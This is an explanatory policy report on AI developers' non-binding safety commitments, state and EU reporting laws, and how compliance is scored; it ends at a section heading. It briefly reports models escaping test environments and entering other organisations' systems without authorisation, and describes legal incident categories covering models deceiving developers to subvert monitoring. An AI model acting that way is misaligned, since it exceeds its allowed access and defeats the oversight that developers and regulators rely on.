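# Tracking AI developers' non-binding safety commitments through reporting duties

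## What are non-binding AI safety commitments, and what would a usable measure of them need?

A non-binding AI safety commitment is a company's public statement that it will test, secure, disclose or hold back its AI systems in some stated way, made without a legal duty to do so. A company that breaks such a commitment faces no legal penalty for the breach itself. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have made many of these commitments since 2023, some individually and some jointly. Most joint commitments were made at a government's invitation. The main joint sets are the commitments that the White House obtained in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. None is longer than a few pages. They differ in what they ask of companies and in how much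 they help outsiders check whether the companies kept their word.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the announcement under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the 16th company in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

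The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies promised to "red-team" their models (have people attack them to find faults), with attention to weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For trust, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, prioritize research on societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and early cancer detection.

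Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A company either has a bounty scheme for reported flaws or does not. But the companies also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to do that.

The companies promised to publish transparency reports, often called model cards or system cards, with new models. Such reports state a model's capabilities, limits, suitable uses and risk assessments. The companies agreed to include the safety evaluations they had run (as far as they could responsibly disclose them), significant limits on performance, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial tests. These items all concern the model. No company promised to report on whether it had kept the other seven promises, and the White House didn't name a body to receive such a report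 or set a format or date for it. Outside researchers who later scored the companies had to work from whatever the companies had chosen to publish.

The promises also have no clear end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened or whether a single state's law would count.

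### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a second set of commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai signed in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

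The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes how such a framework should work. The company first sets thresholds, which are levels of risk that it would regard as intolerable without safeguards. It assesses each model against them before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard is enough, it does not develop or deploy the model.

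Here the companies did promise some reporting on their own compliance. They agreed to "provide public transparency" on how they were carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. If information was too sensitive to publish, they were still supposed to share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing whether a company adhered to its framework, so a company could truthfully answer "not at all" and still have kept the promise. Apart from the deadline of the French summit, there was no timetable, no common format, and no institution responsible for reading the companies' reports.

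The deadline did at least let outsiders count how many signatories had published a framework. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has compared the published frameworks since August 2024. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists 12 companies with a framework, all of them among the 20 signatories. By that count, eight signatories had still not published one, the most visible thing they had promised, about ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

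### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. All six companies had already joined the Seoul commitments. The Accord is much shorter than its predecessors, at 308 words according to an article that the Utah broadcaster KSL carried in October 2026.

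It consists mainly of four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into or entering systems in unintended ways.
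2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these and sees that the company remedies any problems.

The accord goes further than Seoul in one respect, because a company that has promised to work with an outside auditor can no longer answer "not at all". But the reports go only to the company's board. The text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes no promise to publish the auditors' findings or send them to an agency. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is also no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore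 both report a clean audit after examinations of very different rigor. When reporters asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not directly answer, according to KSL.

A process for checking compliance may still emerge. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, and on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to write a report within 120 days. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), that report will cover the risks and opportunities of AI in general, a much wider subject than whether the six companies have kept their commitments.

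### Why governments and companies choose promises, and why critics distrust them

The most obvious reason for governments to use non-binding commitments is speed. In 2023 the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action." Companies adopted them immediately, while officials were still drafting an executive order and Congress had passed no equivalent law. Governments can also obtain commitments from foreign companies more easily than they can regulate them. The British and South Korean governments could not easily have legislated for a developer in China, but they could get it to sign a commitment.

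There is also doubt about what the right rule would be. The 2023 text describes evaluating model safety as an open area of scientific inquiry, and a legislature that had written that summer's tests into law might well have required the wrong ones. Supporters of the Seoul commitments made this argument in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, valued the commitments' flexibility "to allow for change as the landscape evolves", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed their emphasis on refining methods as the science advances.

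Some supporters of non-binding commitments see them as a step towards regulation, while others prefer them to regulation. The Biden administration presented its commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher and Turing Prize winner, thought it obvious that regulation would have to accompany the Seoul commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic law. In 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Accord says only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, who signed it as Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's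 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treated the job as done.

Critics start from the lack of enforcement, and can cite at least one precedent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report repeated in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This evidence is second-hand, and it doesn't show that the developers refused access. But the promise was specific, and the agreement had no reporting procedure that would have brought the matter to light, so it was left to journalists to report it.

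KSL's article collects several sharper objections to the Accord. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), observed that the 2023 commitments had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, and that the Accord has none. She also said that self-regulation has consistently failed, a broader claim that would need a record of companies' conduct to support it. A good measure would supply that record. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who was hopeful about the Seoul commitments, expected them to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". His expectation and Myers West's claim both depend on such evidence, though the two disagree about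 what it would show.

### Binding conduct and binding reports

People who argue over whether a safety promise is "binding" tend to conflate whether the law requires the company to do what it promised with whether the law requires it to report on what it did. The law can impose both duties, either one alone, or neither, and examples of all four exist.

| | The law requires a report | The law requires no report |
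|---|---|---|
| **The law requires the conduct** | California's SB 53: a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it | Section 5 of the FTC Act: a company may not deceive the public, but files no regular report on whether it kept its promises |
| **The law does not require the conduct** | The Biden administration's rule on test results, since cancelled: developers had to share safety test results with the government, but no result barred a release | The 2026 Accord: six companies promised controls and audits, and owe nobody an account of them |

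People most often overlook the lower left-hand cell. A legislature that does not know which safeguards to require can still require companies to report which ones they use. SB 53, in the upper left-hand cell, only partly fits there, because the developer writes the framework that the statute obliges it to follow.

Breaking a "non-binding" commitment carries no legal penalty of its own, but Section 5 of the FTC Act still limits what a company can say. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the FTC has in the past treated a company's failure to keep certain public promises as a possible unfair or deceptive practice. The offence would be misleading the public, and the unsafe act would matter only as proof. A company that openly withdrew a promise before acting against it would presumably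 be in a stronger position than one that kept the promise on its website and ignored it.

"Non-justiciable", a term from constitutional law, means something different. A provision is non-justiciable if no court may rule on whether anyone has obeyed it, even if the text says that someone "shall" do something. Some constitutions set goals of this kind for governments, which then have a duty that no citizen can sue over. An AI company's promise normally does not create even a duty. In both cases, no judge will establish whether the commitment was kept, so somebody else has to find out.

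### Five tests of a measure

Anyone can score companies out of 100 on how well they keep their promises. Whether outsiders can learn anything about the companies' conduct from those scores depends on how well the scores meet five tests.

*Coverage* is whether the measure reaches the conduct that matters. The 2023 promise of transparency reports applied to significant public releases, so a model that a company used only internally required no report, however capable it was. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. A measure confined to product launches would miss such events. It would also miss any undertaking that outsiders cannot read. This problem arose in August 2026, when the government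 had not published its rules for frontier developers, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

A measure has *validity* to the degree that it measures the conduct it is said to measure. A tally of published safety frameworks would give xAI and Amazon full marks, although METR found no conditions in either framework for halting the development of a model, the most demanding thing the Seoul signatories promised. METR found such conditions in eight of the 12 frameworks. Reading the frameworks more closely would improve the tally only up to a point, because a company can write an excellent procedure and not follow it.

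*Reliability* is how often two people give the same score when they score the same evidence separately, usually called inter-rater agreement. Vague promises lower it. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, but the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk or on safeguards, so one careful scorer might pass those companies and another might fail them. A narrow question with a stated test, known as an indicator, reduces such disagreement. It does not improve validity, because two scorers will agree on whether a document exists even if that is the wrong thing to measure.

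A score also needs *comparability*, both between companies and over time. The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments did not all make the same promises, because the scope clause changed between the two rounds. In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the current industry frontier. In the September version, published in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. A middling new model could therefore fall within the promise Cohere made in September but outside the one OpenAI made in July, and a scorer who asked both companies for a report would be holding them to different promises under the same heading. The July clause is also hard to apply over time, because "current" could mean the frontier in that month, which would cover almost every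 leading model since, or the frontier at the time of each later release, which would cover only models that surpass all existing ones.

The last test is *verifiability*, which means that someone other than the reporter can check a reported claim against evidence the reporter does not control. An outsider can confirm that a company has published a model card, but checking a claim that only staff who need the model weights can reach them requires access records that the company holds. The Seoul text acknowledges this problem by stating that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not say who should be able to make that assessment.

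Meeting all five requirements at once is difficult, and verifiability and validity conflict most often. Outsiders can most easily confirm facts about publication, such as whether a document was on a website by a certain date. The facts that bear most directly on safety, such as what a test found and whether anyone delayed a release because of it, are usually in company records. If a scorer accepts only what outsiders can confirm, the score will measure companies' paperwork. Accepting the companies' own word for the rest makes the score depend on how candid they are.

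## What must AI developers report by law, and who sees it?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force on 1 January 2026 and turned several of these voluntary disclosures into legal duties. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since enacted their own versions. The European Union has separate legal duties, and the G7 countries have a voluntary reporting scheme.

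The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them gave the public consistent or sufficient information. Legislators therefore wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act makes reporting mandatory but does much less to standardize it.

### Which developers and which risks SB 53 covers

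The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

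Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored all three would owe no penalty under the Act.

Outsiders may struggle to tell which companies are covered, because developers do not have to disclose how much computing power they used and California keeps no register of covered companies. The legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

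The Act also covers a narrow set of harms. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This excludes a chatbot that harms thousands of users in separate incidents. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

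### A framework that the developer writes and must then obey

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and its response to incidents. Much of this repeats what the Seoul signatories had promised. The Act leaves each company to set its own thresholds and choose its own safeguards, and does not require a company to stop if it has no adequate safeguard.

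The law then binds the company to what it writes under those headings. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's Attorney General can sue.

Suppose a company's framework says that it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that a second team must approve the safeguards before any model above a stated threshold goes on sale. In 2025, a company that skipped the second team's approval would only have broken a promise. Now the Attorney General can sue, and the court would apply the company's own rule. Falsely claiming in its report on the model that the approval took place would be a second violation. If the framework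 said only that the company "may seek" a second opinion "where appropriate", the Attorney General would probably have no grounds to sue, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaching its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Two features of the Act limit the threat of a penalty. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, although the Act does not define what counts as a single violation, and a court might find many in one episode. A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

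### Which promises the Act hardens

Large developers now have a legal duty to publish the framework promised at Seoul. A company's promises about thresholds, safeguards and the security of weights become enforceable to the extent that it writes them into its framework. The same applies to the promise to halt a model that cannot be made safe enough, but METR found no such promise in four companies' frameworks, and the law does not require those companies to add one.

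A framework must describe how the company approaches the use of third-party assessors, but a company could apparently meet this requirement by describing an approach that uses none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this part of the Californian and New York laws "a self-described policy commitment".

The Act doesn't cover many of the 2023 White House promises, such as those to study bias, mark AI-generated images, prioritize research on societal risks and help with climate change, because a framework only has to address catastrophic risk. It also doesn't cover promises that a company makes in a speech or joint accord but never copies into its framework. For example, the six signatories of the 2026 Accord could include their promised board committees under internal governance in their frameworks, but the Act doesn't require them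 to.

### When a broken promise is a false statement

The Act bans frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban is not limited to official filings, so it should cover blog posts and interviews. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

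The California Legislature also left other law in force, so the FTC can still treat a broken promise as deception under Section 5. The FTC considers whether the claim is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and whether the claim matters to their choices, but it does not have to prove intent. In 2014 Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear, although no law required the messages to disappear.

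An AI company makes a similar kind of claim when it tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities. A promise about the future is harder to attack because it was not necessarily false when the company made it. The FTC would need to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after dropping the practice. It would also need to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be hard for a promise about board committees, since few people choose a chatbot on that basis. SB 53 removes this second difficulty because the Attorney General does not have to show that a customer was misled. But SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk and, unlike the FTC's test, has an exception for good faith. Together, the two laws give companies a good reason to avoid false claims about their current practices, but put much less pressure on companies that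 describe what they hope to do.

### What developers report, and when

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These items provide little information about safety. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of the framework. Developers can meet these requirements by including all the information in a model card or system card.

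The last of those summaries is the closest the Act comes to requiring a public report on compliance, which the companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 never promised. A large developer must now give some account of how it followed its framework for each new model, and it risks a penalty if that account is false. The Act does not specify the summary's length or what evidence it should include, so scorers will have no common basis for comparing companies' summaries.

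To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation, so a model that a company uses only in-house requires no transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office.

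As worded, this duty applies to assessments the company has made, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarize unless its framework committed it to making them. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need it. SB 53 thus partly closes the gap that the 2023 promises left on internal use, but only the state receives the information.

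A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office can be short. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

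The definition excludes more than one might expect. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

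A developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights to the state unless someone was hurt. (The whistleblower part of the same Act has a broader definition, under which damage to or loss of property is also enough.) The developer also would not have to report that a model had broken into another company's computers, if the model injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and did not deceive its developer. A low number of incident reports would therefore be weak evidence that little had gone wrong.

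The incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Instead, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due from 1 January 2027, so the public still had no official count at the beginning of December 2026. The annual report will help little in judging any one company. If it lists two incidents, readers will not know whether one developer had both, or which developers had none.

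California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Act does not require anyone to compare the two versions, and it does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a company's records. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the law's approach as "trust but verify". For now, verification in California depends mostly on employees who speak up and on what the Attorney General can find out by suing.

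### New York and Illinois

New York's law, the RAISE Act, began as a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law and the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require identical.

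The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject. The New York wording gives officials slightly better grounds to reject a vague framework.

The laws differ more in who receives the reports and what the recipients can do with them. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the state's law. Developers must report an incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has, so a long internal investigation does not postpone the deadline. The office can also write rules, and under the Act it may consider further reporting or publication, including information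 after an incident. California's Act gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. In New York, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts and renew it at least every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. An outsider who wants to score every covered company could start from that list, though any company that wrongly believes it is exempt would be missing.

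The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed in early July 2026 with the same thresholds and definitions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers must supply the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which will make the summaries easier to collect but won't make it easier to compare tests that companies designed differently. Disclosure statements begin in January 2027. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins in January 2028, as does a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires.

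The shared template weakens the common complaint that companies face a different regime in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state laws. But the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, included RAISE in a list of ten bad types of state AI policy, which it says together bury technology in paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also calls the law another unique state standard, with the 72-hour deadline as the main example. A company that operates in all three states can comply with their different deadlines by meeting the shortest one.

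### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates conduct directly, and most of the reports it requires go to a regulator. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office can request, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content.

Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their providers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over such definitions and scope, which can seem small, have held up legislation in the past. Because the definitions differ, anyone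 comparing companies may also find that a model has a risk report in the EU but not in California.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even for a company with $500 million in turnover, the smallest that California counts as large, that maximum is many times California's limit for a single violation.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily, and signatories can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. Like SB 53, the Act gives legal weight to a text that a company chose to adopt, but under SB 53 each company writes its own.

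Signatories covered by the Code's chapter on safety and security write a framework, give it to the AI Office, and send the office a report on each model before release. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, a case that California's definition leaves out.

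The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?* points out that, unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not require companies to publish their safety protocols. The EU's regulator is thus better placed than California's to check a company's claims, while outside researchers learn more from the Californian documents.

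### Public reports without a legal duty

In October 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of their Hiroshima process. Reporting on the code is also voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a common questionnaire on how organisations follow the code, and it publishes the answers.

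Twenty organisations had responded by the time of the OECD's first review, *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025). The review found that they used a range of methods to identify risks, including adversarial tests, and that most were still at an early stage with tools for marking AI-generated content. These findings are based on what the organisations chose to report, which the OECD did not check against company records.

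Unlike the American laws, the questionnaire has the same questions for every organisation, which makes the answers easier to compare. But no company has to answer, so the sample leaves out those that chose not to, and there is no special penalty for a flattering answer. A researcher who treated the 20 respondents as typical of developers would probably overestimate how well the industry was doing.

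### Who sees what

| What the developer reports | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, and reasons for changing it (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | The public, through the developer's website | The framework and the reasons, minus redactions |
| Transparency report with each new model (all three states) | The public, through the developer's website | Basic facts; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, their results and steps taken to follow the framework |
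| Assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months (all three states) | The responsible state office | Nothing |
| Critical safety incidents | California: Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days. New York: the new office, within 72 hours. Illinois: emergency agency and Attorney General, within 72 hours | Anonymous totals in annual reports, the first due from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois |
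| Incidents with an imminent risk of death or serious injury (all three states) | A suitable authority, within 24 hours | Nothing at the time |
| Ownership and contacts (New York and Illinois, from 2027) | The responsible state office | A list of the companies that have filed |
| Yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The public, the emergency agency and the Attorney General | A summary and a redacted report |
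| Framework and model reports under the EU Code | The AI Office | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| Serious incidents under the EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |
| Answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire (voluntary) | The OECD | The full answers |

The documents that reach the public mostly describe procedures and the company's own assessments. Incident reports go to officials, as do reports about models that nobody outside the company can use. There are decent reasons to keep these reports confidential. The California Legislature found that publishing incident reports and internal-use assessments could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, and companies might also write less candid reports if they expected them to be published. But confidentiality means researchers have to score companies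 using the documents that contain the least information about their conduct.

New York may disclose more. Its annual report can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other protected material, and the law does not limit the report to totals. The Illinois agency has the same discretion. How much is disclosed will depend largely on whether officials use this discretion.

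### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

Federal law could still override or replace all these state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides (preempts) it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. New York would also accept such compliance but would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

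Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump issued an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that it views as too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In July the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already implicitly overrides some state AI laws.

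Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's measures is a statute.

Industry's case for a single national rule rests on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Because it covers state AI laws in general, it is of little use for judging the gain from removing three similar laws that apply only to developers of the largest models.

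Federal preemption would not necessarily reduce reporting. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. It would also have required published frameworks and audits every six months, and set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A developer that ignored its framework for a month could have owed far more under that draft than under SB 53.

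In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing further substantive duties on developers over incident reports, outside audits and risk disclosure. Those are the main subjects of the three state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead make federal rules a floor and keep state laws that protect the public more. The full text had not appeared by the end of that month. A floor would raise the question of who decides which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly be more protective than a federal deadline of 15 days, but it is harder to rank a state law with fast, secret incident reports against a federal one with slower, public ones.

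Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be a priority in the new Congress, but they say it is unclear what any legislation would look like and think the states may move faster. At the start of December 2026, no federal statute had displaced any of the three laws, and New York's was due to take effect within weeks.

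## How are pledges turned into scores, and what have the scores shown?

Someone has to turn the documents companies publish into a judgment about each company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Their evidence stops at 31 December 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model was o1 and Anthropic's was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores predate all the state laws on frontier AI taking effect, and they aren't a verdict on any company today. The method is still worth studying because the researchers published a reason for each score and anyone can redo the sums.

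### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang and colleagues first split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the text. The promise to publish reports on new models, which lists many items, became seven indicators, and the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws became two. Scoring 16 companies therefore meant answering 480 questions.

The researchers used only evidence that the companies had chosen to publish, such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts, usage policies and safety frameworks, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. To catch documents they had missed, they also ran each question through Perplexity, an AI search service, and read what it found. They considered this rule fair because "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". A company could therefore raise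 its score by publishing more, without changing anything else.

Two of the four authors then answered all 480 questions separately, with a source and a quotation for each answer. Where they disagreed, the whole group discussed the case and settled on a score. They also tightened the written tests during scoring as disagreements arose.

For questions about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship, but the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. They treated Phi-4, a small model, as Microsoft's flagship. Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although on a strict reading it had never promised a report on such a model.

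### How a vague promise becomes a test

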